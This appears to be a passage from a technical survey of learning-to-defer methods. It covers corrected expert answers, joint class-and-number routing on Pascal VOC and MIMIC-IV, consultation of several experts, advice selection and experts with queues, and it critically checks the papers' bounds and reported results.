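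*When No-Rejection Learning Is Optimal for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines the opposite approach, which first trains the predictor as if rejection didn't exist and then learns when to reject. This is two-stage training in which every rejection incurs the same loss. As in deferral, the approach loses nothing if the first stage finds the best predictor for every input, which under squared error is μ. But a linear predictor on curved data may fit the cases the system will keep less well because it is also fitting noisy cases that the system will reject.

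*Regression under Human Assistance*, by De, Koley and colleagues (2020), replaces the fixed penalty with a human. As Mao and colleagues describe it, an approximate procedure fits a linear model and decides which training cases the human should take. Those decisions apply only to the training cases, so the method uses nearest neighbours to decide about new ones. Of these authors, only Cheng and colleagues studied surrogate losses for the problem.

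### Correcting an expert's number before using it

A number that is always too high by the same amount can be corrected by subtraction, whereas a wrong class label is hard to repair. Suppose the predictor in the first example is off by 2, so its expected cost is 8. The expert costs 11, so the predictor should answer. But if the expert's squared bias of 5 comes from always answering 2.24 too high, subtracting 2.24 lowers its error from 9 to 4. Adding the fee of 2 brings the expert's cost to 6, so the system should defer.

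The standard deferral loss can't discover this, because it uses the expert's answer unchanged. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (October 2026), Montreuil and colleagues let the system correct the answer first. If expert *j* answers $M_j$, the final prediction is

$$\hat Y = M_j+\Delta_j\left(M_j-h(x)\right).$$

The correction $\Delta_j$ is a function of how far the expert disagrees with the predictor. The system has to choose this function before it consults the expert. In the experiments it is a cubic polynomial, so it can subtract a constant, rescale the disagreement or treat large disagreements differently from small ones.

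In one of the paper's examples, the predictor always answers 0 and the outcome is either 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. The expert knows the outcome but adds 0.2 + 0.1*x* to it. At *x* = 1 the expert's answer is off by 0.3, so its squared error is 0.09, the same as the predictor's. Subtracting 0.2 + 0.1*x* from the expert's answer removes its error entirely.

The method learns online, from cases that arrive one at a time. The system sees the true outcome after every case, but it sees an expert's answer only if it pays for it. This creates a problem that ordinary deferral doesn't have. Early corrections are poor, so a good expert can look like a bad choice. If the system then stops asking that expert, it gets no more answers to improve the correction with.

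Montreuil and colleagues limit how much the early errors can distort the router's estimates. They prove a bound on the total error from learning the corrections, and give less weight to observations made when the system had little data on similar cases. They also add a bonus for experts whose corrected cost might still be low. The router estimates expected squared errors with linear regression and then adds the fees. It has no softmax over agents, so a larger pool doesn't flatten its estimates.

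Over *T* cases, the expected extra loss compared with choosing the ideal expert and correction for every case grows no faster than √*T* log(*T* + 1), so the average extra loss per case goes to zero. The guarantee requires the expected errors to be linear functions of features the system can observe and, for each expert, one fixed formula to give that expert's best correction on every case.

The authors compared the method with seven others that use the experts' answers unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error plus fees, with the best of the seven for each data stream:

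| Data stream | With correction | Best method without correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne temperatures | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
| Delhi weather | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

On Jena and Delhi, the system consulted an expert on every test case, so the gain must have come from the corrections and the choice of expert, not from deciding when to defer. In a further comparison, other routers used the same correction method. The new router matched the better of two alternatives on three streams and beat both on Delhi. Correction therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in the table.

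The advantage depends on the penalty for consulting an expert. On Jena, the authors raised this penalty from about 0.17 to 50 times that amount and chose new settings at each value. The share of cases sent to an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%. The system's lead over the best method without correction shrank from 0.31 to 0.008, as expected when the predictor gives almost every answer.

These experiments include experts who leave and return, but the guarantee assumes that each expert's correction formula stays fixed. A slowly drifting sensor would violate that assumption. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) studies deferral for time series in which the experts' performance changes.

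## Deferral when each case needs both a class and a number

An object detector names each object in an image and gives the coordinates of a box around it. The name is a class and the coordinates are numbers, and the detector can get either or both wrong. A single agent should handle the whole image, because combining one detector's names with another's boxes would mean matching two lists that may differ in length.

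Other pairs of outputs are easy to separate. A hospital might want to predict whether a patient will die during the next visit and how long the current stay will last. A doctor could answer the first question and a model the second, and their answers could not contradict each other. Using one agent for both can still make sense if an expert who has read the file for one question can answer the other without extra work.

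In their multi-task paper, Montreuil and colleagues always send the whole case to one agent. They tested this on object detection, where it is necessary, and on hospital records, where the class and the number could go to different agents.

### The model and its costs

The base predictor is a network with a shared encoder ψ, which turns the input into a list of features, and two heads. One head, $h_1$, uses the features to pick a class, and the other, $h_2$, uses them to predict a number. Developers train all three parts in the first stage. Each expert *j* also returns a class $g_{j1}(x)$ and a number $g_{j2}(x)$. If the true class is *y* and the true number is *t*, the costs are

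$$c_0 = \lambda_1\mathbf{1}\{h_1(\psi(x))\neq y\}+\lambda_2\,\mathsf{L}(h_2(\psi(x)),t),$$

$$c_j = \lambda_1\mathbf{1}\{g_{j1}(x)\neq y\}+\lambda_2\,\mathsf{L}(g_{j2}(x),t)+\beta_j,$$

where $\mathsf{L}$ is a regression loss such as squared error. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set an exchange rate between the two kinds of error, and the fee β_j has to be on the same scale as both.

The table shows invented expected errors for one patient, with no fees:

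| Agent | Chance of a wrong class | Expected error of the number | Cost, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Cost, λ₁ = 5, λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.50 |

Expert 2 should answer if both kinds of mistake have equal weight, but expert 1 should answer if a wrong class counts five times as much as an error in the number. More data can't settle which weights are right, because the weights express how much the developers care about each kind of mistake.

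*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model but lets the cost be any bounded, nonnegative measure of how good the two answers are together, not just a weighted sum. Object detection needs such a joint measure because a well-placed box has little value if its label is wrong.

### The router's loss and its lowest value

The router's loss is the one from two-stage regression, with the new costs in place of the old:

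$$L_h(r,x,y,t)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\ell(r,x,j),\qquad \tau_j=\sum_{k\neq j}c_k.$$

Each agent's weight τ_j is the sum of all the other agents' costs. The regression method in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* already allowed any bounded regression loss and costs that depend on the true answer. Predicting both a class and a number therefore changes the cost values but not the training procedure.

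Montreuil and colleagues also work out the lowest value that this loss can reach at a single input. Let $\bar\tau_j$ be the expected weight of agent *j* there and *T* the sum of these weights, which equals *J* times the summed expected costs of all agents. For the logistic loss, the lowest value is

$$T\,H\!\left(\frac{\bar\tau_0}{T},\dots,\frac{\bar\tau_J}{T}\right),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

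*H* is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The mean absolute error has a simpler minimum, *T* minus the largest weight.

For the invented patient with equal weights, the three agents' weights are 2.2, 2.0 and 2.4, and *T* is 6.6. The lowest logistic loss is 7.233. A router that gives every agent the same probability has a loss of 7.251, which is 0.25% higher. The gap is small because summing the costs again reduces the relative differences between agents.

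The average of these lowest values over inputs is the pointwise term of the surrogate's minimizability gap. Nobody can calculate the gap exactly from real data, because that requires knowing the expected cost of every agent at every input. A developer who knew those costs could pick the agent with the lowest expected cost for each input and wouldn't need to train a router.

With costs averaged over the whole data set, the formula gives the lowest loss that a router can reach if it ignores its input. If training ends close to this value, the router has learned little about which cases suit which agent.

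### What the bound adds

The consistency bound has the same two parts as before, one for the router and one for the frozen predictor. If ε is the router's excess surrogate loss with its gap, the bound for the logistic loss implies

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r)-B_{\text{point}}\;\le\;\sqrt{2T\varepsilon}\;+\;\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\bar c_0(h,X)-\inf_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bar c_0(h',X)\Big].$$

In the theorem, *T* is for a single input, but ε is an average over all inputs. Jensen's inequality allows *T* to be replaced by its average, because √(*Tε*) is jointly concave in *T* and ε. This is better than the regression bound, which uses each agent's highest possible cost.

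Multiplying every cost by ten makes no difference, since both sides of the bound grow tenfold, but adding a bad expert loosens the bound. If we add a third expert for the invented patient, with an expected cost of 20 because of wild guesses about the number, *T* rises from 6.6 to 69.9. The same guarantee then requires an excess surrogate loss about ten times smaller, even though the router should never choose this expert.

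### Head error and encoder error

Montreuil and colleagues also make explicit how the shared encoder enters the bound. Write $C(\psi,h_1,h_2)$ for the predictor's average cost when it answers every case. Its excess over the best network in the class splits into

$$\underbrace{C(\psi,h_1,h_2)-\inf_{h_1',h_2'}C(\psi,h_1',h_2')}_{\text{head error}}+\underbrace{\inf_{h_1',h_2'}C(\psi,h_1',h_2')-\inf_{\psi',h_1',h_2'}C(\psi',h_1',h_2')}_{\text{encoder error}}.$$

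The head error is the amount of error developers could remove by retraining the heads on the existing features. The encoder error is the additional amount they could remove with better features.

Developers can estimate the head error by keeping the encoder fixed, fitting new heads and comparing the costs on held-out cases. When the cost is a weighted sum, each head affects only its own part, so they can test the two heads separately. For a linear head with squared error, the best fit on the training data is easy to find. Finding the linear classification head with the fewest mistakes is intractable in general, but a head trained with cross-entropy gives a usable estimate.

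The encoder error is much harder to measure, because it depends on the best encoder in the class, whose performance is unknown. Finding a better network gives only a lower bound on the total excess. Suppose a frozen network has an average cost of 1.85, new heads lower it to 1.75, and fine-tuning the whole network lowers it to 1.60. The total excess is then at least 0.25, of which at least 0.10 is head error. The remaining 0.15 is encoder error only if the new heads were the best possible for the old features. Even then, the encoder error could be larger, because a still better encoder might exist.

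The split between encoder error and head error also depends on whether one takes the infimum separately at each input or after averaging over inputs. The predictor's term in the bound takes it at each input. A linear head with an intercept can output any class and any number at a single input, whatever features it receives, so the encoder error is zero even for a useless encoder, and the split attributes all the error to the heads. The split is informative only for averages, and it then leaves a minimizability gap that belongs to neither part.

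Even a good estimate of the two errors would be only a rough guide to what to fix, because both include cases that the router will pass to an expert, where the predictor's mistakes don't affect the result. A team deciding whether to retrain its heads would learn more by repeating the comparison on only the cases the router leaves to the predictor. The encoder split is useful as a list of possible causes, but it doesn't provide a number to act on.

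### How much data the router needs

A separate theorem in the paper bounds the difference between the deferral loss on training cases and on new ones. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on a given number of cases. Montreuil and colleagues conclude that their learning bounds improve with a richer hypothesis space and more confident experts.

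The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The bound includes the complexities of both heads and the router, and a richer hypothesis class makes these larger. A richer class can lower the training loss, the other part of the bound, but it doesn't shrink the gap between the loss on training cases and the loss on new ones. If the predictor is frozen and the router learns from cases the predictor never saw, the heads' complexities shouldn't matter, because the heads aren't fitted to those cases.

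The formula doesn't support the second half either. Each expert contributes a term for the router's complexity on *Kp*/2 cases, where *K* is the number of training cases and *p* is that expert's rate of wrong classes. With 10,000 training cases, that is 1,000 cases for an expert with a 20% error rate and 100 for one with a 2% error rate. Complexity grows as the number of cases falls, so a better expert makes the printed bound worse. The cause seems to be a factor of *p* that the proof drops. With that factor restored, a better expert improves the bound, as the authors describe.

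### Three detectors on Pascal VOC

Montreuil and colleagues used three detectors on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled the objects and drawn boxes around them. The smallest detector, the base predictor, needs 12.2 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image, and the two experts need 134.4 and 280.3. The router assigns each image as a whole because an image may contain several objects.

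Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects, with the right label and an accurate enough box for each. The three detectors score 39.5, 43.3 and 52.8 out of 100.

The paper defines each detector's cost as its mAP, plus a fee if the detector is an expert. Taken literally, this would give the base predictor the lowest cost, because it has the lowest mAP and no fee, so the best router would never defer. In the experiment, however, the router sent every image to the most accurate detector when the fee was low. The code must therefore have used a cost that falls as mAP rises, such as 1 − mAP.

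The table gives the results for different fees for the largest detector. The computing figures follow from the shares and leave out the router itself. The last column is a baseline that picks the smallest or the largest detector at random, in the proportion that uses the same amount of computing:

| Fee | Kept by smallest | Sent to middle | Sent to largest | Mean GFLOPs | System mAP | Random choice |
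|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 280 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| 0.05 | 7.3% | 0% | 92.7% | 261 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 152 | 49.1 | 46.4 |
| 0.15 | 68.1% | 19.7% | 12.2% | 69 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| 0.20 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 40 | 42.0 | 40.9 |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 15 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12 | 39.5 | 39.5 |

The router beat random choice whenever it used more than one detector, by up to 2.7 points. The random-choice baseline is approximate, because the mAP of a mixed system isn't exactly the average of its detectors' scores. Still, most of these differences are several times the standard deviations over repeated runs, which were at most 0.6 points. The router therefore learned which images benefit from a larger detector.

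At a fee of 0.15, the system scored 44.2 with about 69 GFLOPs per image. Using the middle detector for every image would have scored 43.3 with nearly twice the computation. The largest detector scores 13.3 points higher than the smallest on average, or 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than the fee, so a rule that ignored the image would not use the largest detector. The router still sent it 12.2% of the images, presumably those with an unusually large predicted gain.

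The middle detector's share of images fell from 22.5% to 1.9% as the largest detector's fee rose from 0.20 to 0.30. The largest detector was already receiving no images, so raising its fee alone shouldn't have changed the best choice. The middle detector's share probably fell because its own fee rose too.

### Death and length of stay on MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-IV holds anonymised hospital records for over forty thousand critical care patients. The system used each visit's diagnoses and procedures to predict whether the patient would die during the next visit and how long the current stay would last. Few patients die, so Montreuil and colleagues removed many of the survivors. This left 5,995 cases, 48.2% of them deaths, and they held out a fifth for validation. The predictor used two small transformer networks, one for each output, with no shared encoder, so this experiment does not test the encoder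 split.

The experts were simulated. A clustering algorithm called K-means divided the patients into six groups with similar records, and each expert was always right on some groups and always wrong about death on the others. Outside an expert's groups for length of stay, the expert's answer was a random number. The groups differed between the two tasks:

| Cluster | Right about death | Right about length of stay |
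|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both experts | Both experts |
| 2 | Expert 1 | Neither |
| 3 | Neither | Expert 1 |
| 4 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
| 5 | Expert 2 | Expert 1 |
| 6 | Expert 2 | Expert 2 |

A single expert can answer both questions correctly only in clusters 1 and 6. In clusters 4 and 5, the two experts together can answer both questions, but a router that must choose one expert gets only one correct answer.

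The authors compared their joint router with two routers that each consider one task. The classification router uses the 2023 loss of Mao, Mohri and colleagues, and the regression router uses the cost-sum loss with the error in length of stay alone. All three sent both questions to the agent they chose, and consulting an expert was free. The error in length of stay is the smooth L1 loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The last column adds the error rate for death to the smooth L1 loss with equal weights:

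| System | Accuracy on death | Smooth L1 | Kept / expert 1 / expert 2 | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 60.0% | 1.45 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 1.85 |
| Expert 1 alone | 39.7% | 2.31 | 0 / 100 / 0% | 2.91 |
| Expert 2 alone | 46.2% | 1.92 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 2.46 |
| Classification router | 71.3% | 1.45 | 60 / 1 / 39% | 1.74 |
| Regression router | 50.7% | 1.18 | 38 / 37 / 25% | 1.67 |
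| Joint router | 70.0% | 1.28 | 66 / 12 / 22% | 1.58 |

The joint router has the lowest sum but isn't the best on either task. A single-task router is risky when one agent must answer both questions. The regression router improved predictions of length of stay, but it sent 62% of patients to experts who were often wrong about death, so accuracy fell below that of the predictor alone.

The joint router also did better than a random mix of the other two. Using the classification router for a random 94% of patients and the regression router for the rest would match the joint router's accuracy of 70.0%, but with a smooth L1 loss of about 1.43 instead of 1.28.

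The joint and classification routers differ in accuracy by 1.3 points, or about 16 of the roughly 1,200 held-out patients. The reported variation, 0.1 points for one router and 0.5 for the other, comes from repeated training on the same split. It therefore leaves out the effect of which patients were held out, which alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points. The authors also used the validation cases to choose which version of each router to keep, and they describe no separate test set, so the results for all three routers may be slightly optimistic.

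The theory is too weak to guarantee the improvement. With equal weights, the average costs in the table make *T* about 14.4. The joint router's cost was 0.27 lower than the predictor's, and to guarantee a regret no larger than that, the excess surrogate loss would have to be below 0.0025. A router that ignores the patient can already reach a loss of 15.8, so the joint router's loss would have to be within roughly 0.02% of the minimum.

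#### Experts who are always wrong

The simulated experts are unrealistic even as specialists. Whether a patient dies is a yes-or-no question, so an expert who is always wrong outside certain clusters is as informative there as one who is always right. Reversing every answer from expert 1 would give an accuracy of 60.3%, slightly better than the trained predictor. Real doctors aren't reliably wrong about whole groups of patients, and the groups where they are weak may not match clusters in the recorded data. Routing is easier when expertise depends only on features the router receives as input.

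Which clusters each expert gets for each task also matters. In an earlier version of the paper, each expert had the same clusters for both tasks, and the joint router reached 71% accuracy and a smooth L1 loss of 1.09. The error rate and the loss then summed to 1.38 instead of 1.58. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier predictor had a different design, with a shared transformer and two heads. But one would expect the joint router to do better with shared clusters, since an expert who is right about one output is then right about the other as well.

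That version also compared the router's choices with the best agent for each patient. The router chose correctly for 75% of patients. It deferred 19% when the predictor would have been better, and left 6% to the predictor that it should have deferred.

### How much depends on the weights

With λ₁ = 1, the summed costs of the three routers are 0.287 + 1.45λ₂ for classification, 0.493 + 1.18λ₂ for regression and 0.300 + 1.28λ₂ for the joint router. The joint router has the lowest cost when λ₂ is between about 0.08 and 1.93. The classification router has the lowest cost below this range, and the regression router has the lowest above it.

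The range is wide, so the joint router's advantage doesn't depend on weights of exactly 1. A developer with other priorities would also retrain the joint router, which could extend the range. But the weights still need justifying, because the error in length of stay, like any regression error, depends on its units. If the lengths are in days, switching to hours would multiply large errors by about 24. If the weights stayed the same, mistakes in predicting death would then hardly count, and the regression router would have the lowest overall loss of the three.

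The balanced sample causes a similar problem. Death is much rarer in the full records than in the 5,995 selected cases, so each agent's average cost would differ in an ordinary hospital. A missed death and a false alarm also count equally here, which few hospitals would accept. Developers could weight them separately without changing the form of the loss.

Another test from the earlier version shows how hard it can be to put errors and fees on one scale. The only expert was an oracle that was always right about both outputs. The router deferred 84% of patients with a fee of 0.3, 51% with a fee of 0.7, and none with a fee of 1.0. The authors attribute the last result to the high fee. With equal weights, that explanation can't be right, because never deferring gives an average loss of 0.40 + 1.45 = 1.85, while always deferring to the oracle gives a loss of 1.0.

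Smaller weights could explain the result at a fee of 1.0, but not the whole series. At a fee of 0.3, the system had an error rate of 0.08, a smooth L1 loss of 0.22, and average fees of about 0.25 per patient. To beat asking the oracle every time, its weighted errors had to total less than 0.05, which requires λ₁ to be at most 0.6 and λ₂ at most 0.22. With weights that small, deferral at a fee of 0.7 reduced the weighted errors by less than 0.16 and added 0.36 in fees, so never deferring would have given a lower total loss. Whatever the weights, at least one of these two routers did worse than a rule that needs no training.

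### One router or two

Montreuil and colleagues argue that treating the two tasks separately leads to suboptimal or inconsistent decisions. For MIMIC-IV, they add that independent deferral may do worse because the experts' knowledge differs between the tasks. Their comparison doesn't test this, because each single-task router controlled both outputs. The natural baseline would use the classification router for death and the regression router for length of stay.

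The published figures imply that this rival would have had 71.3% accuracy and a smooth L1 loss of 1.18, better than the joint router on both tasks. With equal weights, its error rate and smooth L1 loss sum to 1.47, compared with 1.58 for the joint router. Because the rival is better on both tasks, its sum would be lower with any positive weights.

For ideal routers, the result follows from simple algebra. Let $a_j$ be agent *j*'s expected cost for the class at some input and $b_j$ its expected cost for the number, with the weights included. Without fees,

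$$\min_j\,(a_j+b_j)\;\ge\;\min_j a_j+\min_k b_k.$$

The two sides are equal only if some agent is best at both tasks. For the invented patient at the start of the section, the best single agent has a loss of 0.90 with equal weights. Taking the class from expert 1 and the number from expert 2 gives a loss of 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. When different agents are best at the two tasks, that is a reason to split the outputs if possible.

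Consultation fees can reverse this result. The joint router consulted experts for 34 of every 100 patients, while the two separate routers would have made 40 and 62 requests, or 102 in total. That total could fall to 76 paid consultations if an expert charges once for both answers and the two routers choose the same expert for the same patients as often as possible. The joint router would become cheaper once the fee exceeded a threshold between 0.17 and 0.27. This calculation uses the same routers at every fee, whereas developers would retrain them for each one.

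Independent routers can also miss a consultation that is worth its fee. Suppose the predictor's expected losses are 0.30 for the class and 0.80 for the number, and an expert who charges 0.25 would lower each by 0.15. Neither router defers, because the reduction of 0.15 on its own task is smaller than the fee, so the total stays at 1.10. A joint router can compare the combined reduction of 0.30 with a single fee and consult the expert, which lowers the total, including the fee, to 1.05.

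Developers could get both advantages by letting one router choose a pair of agents, one for the class and one for the number. The cost of a pair is the first agent's class cost plus the second agent's number cost, with a shared fee counted once. The router can still choose the same agent for both outputs, so the best pair never has a higher cost than the best single agent. Training needs no extra expert answers, because the cost table already contains both errors for every agent. Montreuil and colleagues didn't test such a router.

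The drawback is that there are (*J* + 1)² possible pairs, which is 9 for two experts and 121 for ten, and the cost-sum weights distinguish poorly between so many. An alternative is to estimate each agent's two expected errors separately and use them to find the pair with the lowest cost, which takes 22 estimates for ten experts.

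## Consulting several experts, changing expert pools and tampered inputs

The basic two-stage model assumes that one agent answers each case and that experts see only the input. It also assumes that the pool of experts is fixed, that every expert is always available, and that nobody tampers with the inputs. Most of the work that drops these assumptions dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Asking several agents about one case

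Hospitals often have radiologists, pathologists and surgeons review a cancer case together. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, let a router do something similar by consulting the *k* agents with the highest scores, where the predictor counts as an agent. If $A_k(x)$ is the set of these agents, the loss is the sum of their costs:

$$L_k(r,x,y)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{j\in A_k(x)\}.$$

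For *k* = 1 this is the ordinary deferral loss. Let τ_j be the summed cost of all agents except *j*, which is the weight from two-stage regression. The same algebra as in regression gives

$$L_k=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\mathbf{1}\{j\notin A_k(x)\}-(J-k)\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j.$$

The router does not affect the last term, so the surrogate is the two-stage regression loss for every *k*. Developers can therefore train one router and choose *k* afterwards.

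Montreuil and colleagues prove that the best set contains the *k* agents with the lowest expected costs, and that the surrogate is consistent for every *k*. For frozen predictors, the printed rule has the same flaw as the one in the multi-task paper. With the logistic loss, they show that the router's part of the excess is at most $k\sqrt{2S\varepsilon}$, where ε is the excess surrogate loss and *S* is *J* times the summed average costs of all agents. This bound is *k* times the one for a single agent.

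#### When a second opinion is worth its fee

Suppose that the predictor and two experts each err independently with probability 0.20 on a yes-or-no question, and that consulting each expert adds 0.03 to the expected loss. The predictor alone has an expected loss of 0.20. Consulting expert 1 as well raises it to 0.23, because when the two disagree, neither answer is more likely to be right, so the error probability stays at 0.20.

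A second expert can break the tie. The majority of the three is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so the total cost, including both fees, is 0.164. Consulting expert 2 lowers the error probability by 0.096 for an extra fee of 0.03.

The top-*k* loss doesn't reflect this benefit because it adds up the agents' separate costs. It is 0.20, 0.43 and 0.66 for one, two and three agents, so it is always lowest when only one is asked. It doesn't account for redundancy either. If expert 2 always repeated expert 1's answer, the vote would be wrong with probability 0.20 and the system's cost would be 0.26, but the loss for three agents would still be 0.66.

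Montreuil and colleagues therefore train a separate function to choose *k* for each input, after the router is finished. Its loss is

$$d\big(A_k(x),x,y\big)+\lambda\,\xi\Big(\sum_{j\in A_k(x)}\beta_j\Big),$$

where *d* is the error of the combined answer, such as a majority vote, λ is a weight and ξ is any non-decreasing function. Training treats each possible number of agents as a class and weights it by 1 minus its normalised loss, much as the 2023 loss weights agents. With λ = 1 and fees at face value, the losses in the example are 0.20, 0.23 and 0.164, so the function should choose three agents. If expert 2 is a copy, the last figure is 0.26 and it should choose one.

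But this function only decides how many experts to consult from the top of the router's ranking. Suppose expert 2 is a copy of expert 1, and we add an expert 3 who also has a consultation cost of 0.03 and errs independently with probability 0.22. The best committee is the predictor with experts 1 and 3, at a total cost of 0.170. The ranking puts the copy ahead of expert 3, so the system has to consult all three experts to include expert 3. If the predictor decides ties, this costs slightly more than 0.20, which is no better than consulting nobody.

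The system also has to choose all its agents before seeing any of their predictions. In the original example, asking expert 1 first, and expert 2 only if expert 1 disagrees with the predictor (32% of the time), would give the same voting result but reduce the total cost from 0.164 to about 0.144.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that cascades, which try models in a fixed order until one is confident enough, are a special case of their framework. Their proof treats each model's confidence as a known function of the input, but a real cascade has to run a model to find out that model's confidence.

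Their main experiment predicts Californian house prices with six agents. Consulting all six gave a root mean squared error of 6.21 with total fees of 0.2. Choosing how many agents to consult for each input gave an error of 6.23, with 4.77 agents on average and fees of 0.156, which is 22% lower. This measure seems to score the system by the best answer among the agents it consulted, which nobody can identify without knowing the true price. When the measure averages over the consulted agents instead, extra agents can make the result worse. With this averaged measure, the adaptive system had an error of 8.53 with fees of 0.095, against 10.08 for a fixed number of agents.

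*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) describes a narrower form of joint decision, in which the system answers alone, passes the case to one expert, or combines its answer with one expert's. Developers set a target for the share of cases the system answers alone, and training keeps the actual share close to that target.

### Choosing what to send with the case

An expert may do better with more information, such as retrieved documents or a patient's file. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to choose both the expert and the source of extra information, called advice, before seeing the advice. The cost of each expert-source pair is the expert's error with that source, plus a fee for the expert and a fee for the source.

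Suppose providing a file costs 0.05 and consulting either expert costs nothing. Expert 1 errs with probability 0.20 without the file and 0.18 with it, while expert 2 errs with probability 0.30 without it and 0.05 with it. Ordinary deferral picks expert 1 without the file, at a cost of 0.20. The best choice is expert 2 with the file, at a cost of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. In general, the optimal rule finds the best source of advice for each expert, with no advice as one of the options, and then compares the experts.

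A natural training loss would multiply one term for choosing the expert by another for choosing the source. Montreuil and colleagues prove that such a loss can lead to the wrong expert even with unlimited data. With exponential losses, the router scores an expert whose cost is *u* without advice and *v* with it as $2\sqrt{uv}$, instead of using the smaller of *u* and *v*. If one expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way, their scores are 0.60 and 0.40. The first expert's high cost with advice makes the router pick the second, even though the best choice is the first expert without advice.

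A router that scores every pair of expert and source avoids this problem, but it needs data on every pair. If developers buy a source for only half the training records, they can count each of those records twice, which keeps the estimated costs correct on average but makes them noisy. Suppose a pair makes no errors and always costs 0.20 in fees, and the training loss uses a fixed upper limit of 1.5 on costs. The paper's variance formula then gives the cost estimate a standard deviation of 0.04 after 1,000 records, even though every observation of that pair was identical.

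The remedy uses an expert without advice as a reference, because its errors are known on every training record. The model estimates how often the reference errs, and how often each pair errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference errs with probability 0.2, and a pair errs with probability 0.1 when the reference is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, the pair's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The system then adds the fees.

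Montreuil and colleagues prove a consistency bound for this method with any bounded loss. They also prove that the method reduces the variance when the two conditional error rates are the same across inputs.

The method was tested on FEVER, a fact-checking data set where the advice is retrieved text, and on Sensitive, where the advice consists of sensitive personal attributes. With every source available in training, it had the lowest average loss at every fee tested. In most comparisons at equal budgets, collecting only some sources for each record reduced the loss further. These losses were measured on development data that was also used to choose the reference expert, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

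### Experts who come and go

In 2024, *Learning to Defer to a Population* introduced a router that can work with experts it has never seen, so developers don't have to refit it when the experts change. For each new expert, the router receives a small set of examples of their work, and an attention mechanism finds those most similar to the current case.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers cases that arrive one at a time, with a different set of experts available for each. The system either predicts a class or picks an available expert, and then finds out only whether that choice was right. Unlike in two-stage training, the classifier keeps learning too.

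The surrogate compares only the classes and the experts who are present, so a missing expert's score doesn't affect it. The system gets feedback only on the choices it makes, so it sometimes picks at random among the available options. It weights its observations by inverse probability, as in budgeted deferral.

Dang and colleagues measure regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed linear rule in hindsight. Over *T* cases, expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, and reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many cases. If the scores also meet a condition on how concentrated they are, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and a hundred times as many cases are enough for the same reduction. The main bound also grows with the 3/2 power of the number of classes and experts, so doubling that number makes the bound 2.8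 times as large.

These guarantees require a surrogate with a linear consistency bound, which the logistic loss doesn't have in general. They also require the surrogate's minimizability gap to be zero, which is a strong assumption for linear models. An expert's reliability may change over time, but the best fixed rule can account for this only through input features, such as the date. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the system did learn to route selectively as experts came and went or became less reliable.

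### Experts with a queue

A fixed penalty for consulting an expert doesn't reflect how busy the expert is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can defer to a pool of experts who are always right but can review only a limited number of questions. Deferred questions wait in a queue, and each adds a small penalty for every round it waits.

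The system decides whether to defer using only a confidence level, not the question itself. One way to get this level is to have the model answer several times and count how many answers agree. The optimal rule is to defer when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the review fee plus the expected increase in later costs from lengthening the queue.

For the last question to arrive, the formulas give the exact threshold for deferring. Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, a review adds 0.05, each waiting question adds 0.01 per round, and the experts finish a review in half of all rounds. With *b* questions already waiting, deferring adds 0.06 + 0.02*b*. The system should then defer when at most six questions are waiting if the model is right with probability 0.80, or at most one if that probability is 0.90.

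The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, and the system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and an expert gets to it. If its initial estimate of the accuracy at some level is too high, it stops deferring those questions and never gets the feedback needed to correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues use a cautiously low estimate of each accuracy, which rises as reviews come in. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, applies the optimal rule to these estimates. It defers uncertain levels more often, though less so when the queue is long.

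With *K* confidence levels, its regret grows at most like $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If every accuracy is at least γ away from the decision threshold, the regret grows only like $K\log T/\gamma$. But the threshold changes with the time and the length of the queue, and γ is the smallest nonzero distance between any accuracy and any of these thresholds. In a long run γ could easily be tiny, and then the square-root bound is more useful.

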